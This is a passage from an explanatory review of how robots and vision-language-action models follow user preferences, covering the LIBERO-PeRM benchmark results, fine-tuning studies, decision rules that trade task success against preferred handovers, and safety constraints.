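People can also choose which qualities matter. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators name qualities in their own words, such as speed, carefulness or the formality of a table setting, and compare pairs of attempts on each one separately. They trained a reward model to score attempts on each quality, then trained the robot's policy with those scores as inputs so that a user could later request a high or low score on each.

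Torne and colleagues kept the scores separate instead of combining them in a weighted sum. They argue that a robot can more easily exploit flaws in a single total, and that separate scores let it combine behaviours in new ways. In one simulated task, the data contained fast attempts to put a nut on the left peg and slow attempts to put it on the right, and the goal was to put it on the right quickly. Across six tasks, their method did 38 percentage points better than methods that learned from success labels or from one overall preference.

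### What LIBERO-PeRM measures

These methods all add something to the usual training. Li and colleagues tested whether VLAs follow preferences without it. Their benchmark, LIBERO-PeRM, has 312 simulated tasks, each of which pairs an instruction and a scene with a preference condition, which can also be "no preference". It covers 37 individual preferences:

- Eight concern motion, such as moving higher or keeping away from the stove.
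- Fourteen concern skills, such as picking up an object by its handle or pushing it instead of lifting it.
- Fifteen concern the user's profile, such as a liking for red objects or dairy products.

The prompt states the task and then the preference. Software uses the robot's path to check motion preferences, and the objects the robot handled to check profile preferences. For skill preferences, it checks key points on the path and has a vision-language model inspect images.

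The benchmark reports two scores, the task success rate (SR) and preference satisfaction (SA). For SA, each run gets a label d of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well the robot respected the preference. The formula is

SA = average of (s × d)

where s is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't. As with the product rule, a zero in either factor makes the result zero.

The table shows how six VLAs did without training on the benchmark's preferences. Each pair of numbers gives SR and then SA, in percent.

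| Model | No preference (SR only) | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 / 24.4 | 100 / 25.0 | 19.1 / 19.1 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 / 27.6 | 73.1 / 18.3 | 17.6 / 17.6 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 / 20.7 | 76.9 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 / 7.3 | 64.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 / 10.2 | 71.8 / 3.6 | 0 / 0 |
| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 / 4.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

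π0.5, another Physical Intelligence model, completed nearly every task with a motion or skill preference, but its SA was only about 25 percent. It would be natural to conclude that it fully satisfied the user in one run out of four. The numbers suggest otherwise. Its SA is a quarter of its SR for both kinds of preference, and the same is true of π0-fast on skill preferences and SmolVLA on motion preferences. That is what we would expect if every successful run got a label of 1/4. If some runs had earned full marks and others nothing, the same ratio would be unlikely to turn up four times.

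Li and colleagues say they based the labels on statistics about the robot's movements and on human inspection, but neither the paper nor its appendix defines what earns a 1/4. It could mean that the robot followed the preference slightly, or that it behaved as it would have anyway. A 1/4 can't be an automatic minimum for completing the task, because on skill preferences, SA for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA is only about a twentieth of SR, so at least four-fifths of their successful runs must have scored 0.

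π0.5 rarely did what the user wanted, however one interprets a score of 1/4. Its successful runs averaged 1/4, so at most a third of them can have scored 3/4 or higher.

The profile results show a different kind of failure. SR and SA are identical for all six models, apparently because a robot that picks the wrong object also fails the task, so these scores don't show robots completing a task while neglecting the user. Li and colleagues also report an SA for all preferences combined, but it is hard to interpret. For π0.5 it is 37.9 percent, which can't be an average of the three categories because it is higher than the model's SA in any of them.

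### Teaching preferences by demonstration

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 (trained it further) on demonstrations that respected the preferences. On familiar layouts, SR was 85.0 percent and SA 82.5 percent. When they changed the layout but kept the task and preference, SR fell to 37.5 percent and SA to 28.4 percent.

Dividing SA by SR gives the average label of a successful run, which fell from 0.97 to 0.76. When the robot completed the task, it still mostly followed the preference. The larger problem was that it usually failed the task.

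With 2,250 demonstrations in total, the model learned better from five layouts than from two with more demonstrations each. It also learned better when the data included the same scenes without a preference. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps the model separate the preference from the scene, since it can no longer infer how to behave from the scene alone.

A household robot also has to do ordinary chores for people who haven't stated a preference, so Li and colleagues compared training on preference demonstrations alone, on a mix of preference and ordinary demonstrations, and on ordinary demonstrations followed by preference ones.

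| Score (percent) | Preferences only | Mixed | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR without a preference | not reported | 91.0 | 52.3 |
| SA, motion | 85.4 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| SA, skill | 76.7 | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| SA, user profile | 85.2 | 91.3 | 81.0 |
| SA, preference implied by context | 42.6 | 70.1 | 68.3 |

After sequential training, the robot completed only about half of the ordinary tasks. Mixed training largely avoided this and gave the best results on skill and profile preferences, but it made the robot considerably worse at motion preferences. In the last row, many prompts only hinted at the preference. For example, if a prompt mentions that a mug has just come out of the microwave and is too hot to touch, the robot should pick it up by the handle.

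Models can also forget preferences when they learn a new task. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA to follow requests such as "grasp low" or "grasp high" on eight tasks, then adapted it to a new task with 100 demonstrations, half in each style and none labeled by style. The table shows the results for grasp height.

| Training on the new task | Task success | Followed the request |
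|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 88% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning with the model's own labels | 95% | 90% |
| Fine-tuning with correct labels | 98% | 96% |

With only two grip styles, a robot that ignored the request would still match it about half the time. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore removed the user's control over the grip, even though it raised the success rate by ten points. Developers who measured only success would have thought the model had improved.

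Hong and colleagues' solution is to train the model to recognise styles as well as produce them. Before the model adapts to a new task, a frozen copy labels the style of each new demonstration. The labels were right 96.4 percent of the time across five kinds of preference. With them, the robot followed 83.8 percent of requests in simulation, compared with 59.4 percent for a model that had neither learned to recognise styles nor received labels for the new task. Task success rates were about the same. When the researchers shuffled the labels for grasp height, the robot followed only 55 percent of requests, so the benefit came from matching each label to the right demonstration.

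They also tested a real robot, which had to push a bowl past an obstacle at a small or large distance, and hit a billiard ball directly or off a cushion. It followed 37 of 40 requests with the new method and 21 with ordinary fine-tuning. But the method needs demonstrations of every style that users might request, so it doesn't help someone who wants a style that wasn't demonstrated. The experiments also covered only choices between two named options.

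### Several preferences at once

When given two requests at once, about where to place an object and from what height to release it, Hong and colleagues' robot followed both in 93.8 percent of runs. It had been trained on all four combinations of location and height.

In a harder test, Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on two preferences separately, then asked it to follow both. SR and SA were both 25 percent. They also trained it on a pair of preferences and on one of the two alone, then asked it to follow only the other. The model completed 37.5 percent of the tasks but never followed the preference. It may have learned the pair as a single behaviour instead of two separate preferences.

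Conflicts made the robot less reliable. When two preferences were incompatible, SR was 66 percent and SA 47.8 percent, even though the benchmark scored only the preference the robot followed better. When a preference was incompatible with the task itself, the robot did the task in 33.3 percent of runs, followed the preference in 29.2 percent and did neither in 37.5 percent. These percentages match 8, 7 and 9 runs out of 24, so the gap between the first two may be a single run. The benchmark's scoring prioritizes the task but doesn't test whether the robot notices the conflict or asks the user what to do.

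All of these tests took place in simulation and used preferences that people can put into words and software can check. Fifteen people rated the benchmark's preferences as plausible (8.35 out of 10 on average) and its demonstrations as humanlike (9.11). They did not rate what the six VLAs did, so nobody has checked whether a high SA means a real user would be pleased.

### Steering a finished model

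Developers can also try to change how a VLA behaves without retraining it. *RL²-VLA* (2026) describes methods in which the VLA proposes several actions and a separate model, called a verifier, picks one. The verifier could score each action by Q × F, as the planner does, but it can choose only from the actions the VLA proposes, just as some handover systems can choose only from a list of grips. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) similarly says that most steering methods stay within the range of actions the model already tends to produce.

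Another option is to reword the prompt and leave the VLA unchanged. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) presents a method for finding wording that improves performance. On some tasks, new wording had no effect or made performance worse, so the method estimates how much rewording will help and limits how often it does harm.

Training a model to act outside its usual range takes more work and can make it less reliable. *PrefPI* (2026) repeatedly collected attempts by π0.5, selected those that best matched a preference, such as working faster or taking a wider detour, and used them to steer the model further in that direction. The model changed as intended without demonstrations of the new behaviour, but more aggressive steering reduced task success by 20 to 30 percent. In tests on real robots, one model became nearly twice as fast after feedback on 150 attempts, and success rates stayed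 above 90 percent. The loss of reliability therefore depends on the task and on how far the preference is from what the model already does.

### What people infer from a success rate

Most evaluations would not reveal these differences to users, because they report only success. Sheidlower and colleagues studied how people without robotics expertise interpret success figures. They recruited the 112 participants in their online study through Prolific and excluded 11 who didn't finish or repeatedly failed checks on whether they had read the information.

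Each participant considered 16 household tasks from published evaluations, such as moving a bottle of tea to the fridge. For each task, they first saw a picture of the robot and some combination of four pieces of information: its estimated success rate, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task, and a failure on a similar task. They rated how much they trusted the robot, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the robot's real success rate.

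Participants mostly understood success rates as experts intend. The higher the rate, the more they trusted the robot to do the task alone and the more comfortable they would have been with it in their home. Some used cut-offs, and one felt that anything below 70 percent was unreliable. Descriptions of failures didn't make participants more comfortable, but most found them useful, and many wanted to know more about how the robot might fail and how serious the failures would be.

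People judged individual attempts less accurately. Of the four kinds of information, only the estimated success rate significantly improved predictions, and people who saw it were right 61.9 percent of the time. Since the robots succeeded in about 66 percent of attempts on average, someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. This comparison may slightly understate people's accuracy, because the researchers inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. People may also have been overconfident, since the estimated success rate averaged only about 76 percent when they were most confident.

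The study's estimates were more accurate than a real robot's would be, because the researchers presented measured success rates as the robot's own predictions. A planner can use its Q-values as estimates. For a VLA trained only to imitate, developers would have to add something like Amin and colleagues' value function.

Even an accurate estimate would leave out how the robot does the task. The study didn't ask about preferences, but it suggests that people would trust π0.5 if they heard that it completed every LIBERO-PeRM task that included a skill preference. They couldn't tell from that figure that the robot seldom picked up or put down objects the way the user had asked.

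## When the preferred action is less likely to work

A planner that has numbers for both success and preference can still make a choice that few users would make. In the screwdriver example, the product rule picks the rod plan, which has a 12 percent chance of working, over the handle plan, which has an 80 percent chance. The user would get no screwdriver about seven times out of eight. Whether that is a good choice depends on how much the user values an awkward handover, which the product rule does not take into account.

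### What an awkward handover is worth

Let a comfortable handover be worth 1 to the user, a failed attempt 0, and an awkward handover v. Then v is close to 1 if the user hardly minds turning the screwdriver around, and 0 if they consider an awkward handover no better than a failed attempt.

The rod plan's F-values imply that 63 percent of its working handovers are as the user wanted. So 7.56 percent of all attempts end in a comfortable handover and 4.44 percent in an awkward one. The handle plan gives the user an awkward handover 80 percent of the time and never a comfortable one. Their expected values are:

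- Rod plan: 0.0756 + 0.0444v
- Handle plan: 0.8v

The rod plan is worth more only if v is below about 0.10, that is, if the user values an awkward handover less than about a tenth as much as a comfortable one.

A failure may also leave the user worse off, for example if they have to pick the tool up off the floor. If each failure counts as a loss of d, the expected loss is 0.88d for the rod plan and 0.2d for the handle plan, and the limit on v falls to 0.10 − 0.90d. When d is 0.05, v must be below about 0.055 for the rod plan to be better. Once d reaches 0.11, the rod plan is worse even for a user who sees no value in an awkward handover.

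The same calculation works for any plan. If p is the chance that the plan works and f is the chance that a working plan is as the user wanted, then

value = p × f + p × (1 − f) × v − (1 − p) × d

When v and d are both 0, the value is p × f, the product rule. When v is 1, the value depends only on p, so the planner maximises success alone. The two planners therefore rest on opposite assumptions about the user, and most users are probably somewhere in between.

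A designer who can estimate v can still use multiplication. With d at 0, the formula becomes p × (v + (1 − v) × f), which is the product rule with a preference score that starts at v instead of 0. If v is 0.5, the handle plan scores 0.40, the rod plan scores about 0.10, and the tip plan still scores 0 because its pick is impossible. The robot therefore hands over the screwdriver using the secure grip.

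### Which requests fit the product rule

For an ordinary screwdriver, v is probably well above 0.10. In Ortenzi and colleagues' 2020 experiment, people often used the screwdriver without regrasping it, even when the robot's fingers partly covered the handle. Even someone who receives the metal end can usually turn the tool around quickly with their other hand. But for a person with one usable hand or a weak grip, v could be close to 0.

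The assumption fits some requests much better. A person who asks for a meal without an ingredient they are allergic to gains nothing from a meal that contains it. A knife that arrives blade first can be worse than no knife, in which case v is negative. When v is −1, the handle plan is worth −0.8 and the rod plan 0.03, so the product rule gives the right choice. If v is below about −1.7, the rod plan also has a negative value because some of its handovers go wrong, and the robot would do better not to try.

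Requests about speed, tidiness or how far to the left an object should go mostly fall at the other end. If a robot wipes the table a little too fast, the table still gets wiped. The user's wording can help distinguish the cases, since "never" and "if you can" imply different values of v. A language model that writes preference functions could estimate v from the same instruction, although the estimate would be a guess, like its choice of how many centimetres count as "left".

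### Thresholds, priorities and penalties

Other rules settle the trade-off without requiring an explicit value for v. A threshold rule picks the plan the user most prefers among those with at least a set chance of success. *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, a paper from the 1990s, proposes a planner that looks for a plan with at least a 1 − ε chance of reaching the goal, where the user supplies ε. None of the three screwdriver plans meets a threshold of 0.9, so the robot would need some other way to help. A threshold of 0.5 leaves only the handle plan. A threshold of 0.1 also admits the rod plan, which the robot picks because the user prefers it to the handle plan. With no threshold, the robot picks the tip plan.

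*Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) adds a second goal to the threshold. The operator sets a minimum chance of success, and the planner minimises the average cost of the runs that succeed. In the paper's example, a firefighting drone that crashes after ten seconds has done nothing to put out the fire, so the operator cares how often drones fail and how quickly the successful ones arrive. Similarly, comfort in a handover matters only if the handover takes place.

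They also show how a planner that penalises failure can still choose a poor route. One route always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. Another reaches it 40 percent of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails early at a cost of 5 plus a penalty of 10. The second route costs more even when it works, but its average cost is 19, so a planner that minimises average cost chooses it. Raising the penalty fixes this case, but a very large penalty makes the planner maximise the chance of success, whatever threshold the operator sets.

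A priority rule maximises success and uses preference only to break ties, so it chooses the handle plan. LIBERO-PeRM's scoring also puts the task first when a preference conflicts with it. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that strict priority can accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in success. For example, the rule picks a plan that works 90 percent of the time at a cost of 1,000 over one that works 89 percent of the time at a cost of 1.

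Their alternative gives the planner a fixed bonus for reaching the goal, plus a utility that falls as costs rise. The planner can then choose a less reliable plan only if that plan's chance of success, divided by the other plan's, is above a limit that depends on the size of the bonus. If discomfort is the cost, this limit is v. For the rod and handle plans, the ratio is 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15, so the planner cannot choose the rod plan if v is above 0.15. The exact cutoff for v is lower, at 0.10, because some of the rod plan's handovers are awkward too.

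Priority can also be less strict. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) let a planner fall short of the best value on its first objective by up to a set amount, called slack, if this improves the second. Suppose one grip holds 97 percent of the time and another holds 96 percent. With a slack of two percentage points, the robot can use whichever is more comfortable for the receiver. The rod plan would need a slack of 68 points, which no designer is likely to allow.

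The amount of slack can depend on the situation. In Wray and colleagues' example, a car can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner favours those roads and allows no slack. If the driver is alert, it favours the fastest route, perhaps with some slack to include more self-driving. A handover robot could similarly allow little slack for a full cup of coffee and more for a spoon. Slack at each step also adds up over a plan. If a robot gives up 2 percent of its chance of success at each of ten steps, it loses about 18 percent overall, so the allowance for each step has to be much smaller than that for the whole plan.

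A third approach treats preferences as soft constraints, which the user would like the plan to meet but will give up if they take too much effort or conflict with something else. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) separates these from hard constraints, which define the task. For a robot that helps a cook, passing the ingredients in the recipe is a hard constraint, and a preference about how often it opens the cupboards is a soft one. The planner must meet every hard constraint and incurs a penalty for each soft one it breaks.

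The robot's choice depends on when the designer applies that penalty. If it applies only when the robot completes a handover in an unpreferred way, the rule is the expected-value calculation again, with a penalty of 1 − v, and the robot chooses the rod plan for penalties between 0.90 and 2.7. If the planner instead penalizes a poor preference score whether or not the plan works, the rule is a weighted sum, and no penalty makes the robot choose the rod plan.

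The table shows what each rule does with the three plans.

| Rule | Handle plan | Rod plan | Tip plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on success | Above 0.12, up to 0.8 | Above 0, up to 0.12 | No threshold |
| Success first, with slack | Slack below 0.68 | Slack from 0.68 to just under 0.8 | Slack of 0.8 |
| Penalty for completed but unpreferred handovers | Below 0.90 | 0.90 to 2.7 | Never better than not trying |

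Each of the three rules depends on one number, and changing that number can move the robot's choice anywhere from handing the object over by the handle to risking not handing it over at all. The threshold is perhaps the easiest rule for a user to understand, but it also changes the robot's choice most abruptly. Moving it from 0.12 to 0.13 switches the robot from a plan that usually fails to one that usually works.

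Narcomey and colleagues tested only whether a robot could identify the soft constraints. Their simulated users had preferences about whether cupboards should end up open or closed, how many cupboards the robot used, and the order in which it did its jobs. Each user answered ten questions by choosing between two recorded runs. When the answers contained no errors, the best model identified all three preferences 72 percent of the time. With what the researchers call a typical amount of error, the best model did so 22 percent of the time. If the robot misidentifies the preferences, it will penalise itself for the wrong things, and the penalties can't do much good.

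### Personalising only among acceptable plans

Robots can sometimes avoid the trade-off when many plans would work about equally well. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner based on this idea. Programmers write constraints that every plan must satisfy, such as avoiding collisions and staying within the arm's reach. The robot then learns further constraints from the user and looks for a plan that satisfies both sets.

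The main example is a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. It can put the plate in many places, some of which keep its arm from blocking the user's view of the television or a friend. It also chooses a dip, decides whether to speak, and waits for a signal before each bite, such as an open mouth or a button press. These choices don't have to make the robot worse at delivering food.

The robot also experiments only within the programmers' constraints. When it is allowed to explore, it picks the acceptable plan whose outcome it is least sure the user will like. In a simulation where the robot brings books to someone in bed, the robot learned both the person's taste in books and how far they could reach. A version that always used its current best guess settled on the first book and handover position that worked, and learned little more about the person's taste or reach.

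In an online study, sixty people compared the robot's choices with those of a version that didn't learn before each of five imaginary meals. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred the personalised choices (p < 0.005). The other version still used common-sense knowledge from a language model, so it would not have offered peanut butter with chips. In a demonstration on a real robot, one participant had four meals online and a fifth in person. The robot moved the plate to keep the view clear, and when the researchers added a drink to the table, it rearranged the plate and the drink without new feedback about the drink.

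The approach works less well for the screwdriver. The constraints are either met or not, so a programmer has to decide whether a grip that works 12 percent of the time is acceptable. If it isn't, no acceptable plan leaves the handle free, and the robot falls back on a default behaviour. Silver and colleagues also note that some preferences are a matter of degree. A user may want the robot to move as fast as it safely can, which is easier to express as a cost. It isn't clear how a planner should combine several such costs.

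### Finding a better plan

The robot has to choose between a 12 and an 80 percent chance of success partly because its list of plans is short, and it may be able to add to that list. Most of the rod plan's failures happen at the pick, which works only 20 percent of the time. If a failed pick leaves the screwdriver where it was, the robot can try once to pick it up by the rod, then grip the handle if that fails. The user then gets the screwdriver 76 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent under the handle plan, and keeps the rod plan's 7.56 percent chance of a comfortable handover. Ignoring the time lost on failed attempts, this is better than going straight for the handle whenever v is below about 0.65.

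A formula that scores one fixed sequence of skills leaves out the benefit of such a fallback. Roche and colleagues prove that the best policy under a threshold can depend on how much the robot has already spent. In their example, the robot repeats a slow, harmless action for a set number of rounds, then switches to a quicker one that may end the task for good. For similar reasons, a robot could limit how many times it attempts a considerate grip.

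Practice can make the preferred grip more reliable. If v is 0.5, the rod plan becomes a better choice than the handle plan once the pick works about 82 percent of the time. If v is above 0.65, even a perfect pick isn't enough, because the handover works only 60 percent of the time and the robot would have to practise that too. The practice is worth the effort if the robot hands over the tool every day, but not if it will do so only once.

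The robot can also set the tool down to change its grip, or leave the tool on the table for the user to pick up. Suppose it picks up the screwdriver by the handle and succeeds in putting it down beside the user 95 percent of the time, and the user is content with this 60 percent of the time. The plan then scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, more than seven times the rod plan's score. But Thumm and colleagues' system wouldn't look for this plan, because the rod plan scores above 0. With a higher minimum score, the system would search further before accepting a plan that will probably fail.

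Some people would rather have the object on the table anyway. In *Hand Over or Place On The Table?*, Phan and Cosgun (2025) had a robot deliver objects to 15 people who were busy with a typing game. They were more satisfied when the robot put the objects on the table, and found this safer and more intuitive. Direct handovers also made their typing worse. The result may not apply to someone who is waiting with an open hand or who can't reach the table.

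### Asking the user, or handing over the job

If none of these options is good enough, the robot can tell the user the odds and let them choose. The user has already said how they would like to receive the screwdriver, so the useful question is whether they would accept it the wrong way round if the robot will probably fail to offer the handle.

Asking the user isn't always worth the interruption. Suppose v is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9. Without asking, the robot should use the handle plan, which is worth 0.36 on average. If it asks, it can use the rod plan when v is 0 and the handle plan when v is 0.9, which raises the average to about 0.40. The gain is small because the rod plan is worth so little to the users who want it. If practice had raised the success rate of the pick to 95 percent, asking would raise the average by about 0.09.

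Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, built a planner called COIL that weighs such interruptions over a whole series of jobs. For each object it has to put away, the robot can do the job itself, ask what the person prefers, ask them to teach it a skill, or leave the object to them. In the simulations, each option had a cost:

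- 10 when the robot does the job
- 20 for a question about preferences
- 80 when the person does the job
- 50, 100 or 200 for a lesson, depending on how hard the person finds teaching
- 100 if the robot fails, and also 100 if it succeeds in a way the person didn't want.

The last line makes the same assumption as the product rule, that an unpreferred success is as bad as a failure.

Learning a skill takes a lot of effort, but the robot can then use it on every similar object later in the series. It therefore asks for lessons about common objects and leaves rare ones to the person. It asks about a preference only if it expects the answer to save at least as much effort as the question takes. For example, it has little reason to ask which way round someone wants a mug if they will put it away themselves.

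In a test with a real robot arm, 20 objects arrived one at a time on a conveyor belt. Some could be held in two ways. For example, a mug could be held by its handle or its rim. The researchers compared COIL with a planner that asked about preferences whenever its confidence in them was below 80 percent. The table gives averages over four runs.

| | COIL | Comparison planner |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 1 | 2 |
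| Questions about preferences | 1.5 | 14 |
| Objects left to the person | 12.25 | 9.75 |
| Total cost | 870 | 1,075 |

COIL's total cost was 19 percent lower, mainly because it asked far fewer questions. It also left more work to the person, who handled over half of the objects. In a fifth run, the robot couldn't learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because the shiny surface interfered with its camera. COIL stopped after one lesson and left the mugs to the person, while the comparison planner kept asking for more.

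The researchers chose the planner's penalties, and a pretrained model stood in for the human teacher, so the experiment doesn't measure how burdened a real person would feel. The planner also needs the whole series of jobs in advance. It treated a learned skill as working on any object of the same type, so it rarely had to choose between a reliable method and a preferred one.

COIL's cost formula would handle that choice badly. It adds the expected penalty for failure to the expected penalty for an unpreferred result, which gives 120 for the handle plan, 125 for the rod plan and 110 for the tip plan. The robot would leave the screwdriver to the person, because that option has the lowest cost, 80. But if the person couldn't fetch it, the robot would choose the tip plan, as it does when a planner adds success and preference scores.

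Frequent questions would be tiresome, so a robot might instead predict which compromise the user would accept. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that has to put an apple in the sink while someone is washing their hands there. It could wait, find another sink, ask the person to move or ask the user what to do. Each user first picks a solution for 20 situations and rates the urgency of each on a three-level scale. When a similar conflict comes up, GPT-4o reads five of that user's answers, summarises the user's preferences and picks a solution.

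The urgency rating is a rough stand-in for v. A high rating means that the user wants the task finished quickly, while a low rating means that they would accept some loss of time or quality for a more harmonious solution. Someone in a hurry may accept a screwdriver handed to them in any orientation, but they may also have the least patience for a failed attempt.

Li, Peng and colleagues report how well their system detects conflicts, but not how often it predicts the user's choice correctly. It correctly identified whether there was a conflict, and of what type, in 87 percent of 224 test cases, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4o alone. In the cases with a conflict, the figures were 77 and 50 percent. A robot that misses a conflict won't offer the user a compromise. The researchers also assume that every solution on the list will work, so they haven't tested the system with a user whose favourite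 option would probably fail.

### Safety as a limit on both sides

In the expected-value formula, d can stand for a dropped screwdriver but shouldn't be used for an injury. If an injury counts as 10 comfortable handovers, a 1-in-1,000 risk of one lowers a plan's value by only 0.01, and a slightly more comfortable or reliable grip could outweigh that. COIL has this weakness. It describes collisions as something the robot must not cause, but gives each one a penalty of 100, the same as for putting an object in the wrong bin.

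Thumm and colleagues enforce safety with a separate controller, and Silver and colleagues use constraints that personalisation can't relax, so safety isn't part of the score in either case. The robot then stays within the safe speed near a person even if the user wants it to hurry or the planner finds that a faster movement is more likely to work.

If handing over a knife blade-first could cut the user, a rule should exclude that handover before any scoring begins, whether or not the user has mentioned it. The handover seems to be the best case for the product rule, because the user would rather have nothing, but relying on the product rule would make their safety depend on a language model writing the right preference function.

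The limit has to be one the robot can meet, such as a maximum speed or contact force near a person, because a demand for no risk would rule out every plan. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their robot is safe only if its programmers have specified the right constraints. For example, a collision check that covers the arm but not the knife in its gripper would still let the robot move the blade into someone's hand.
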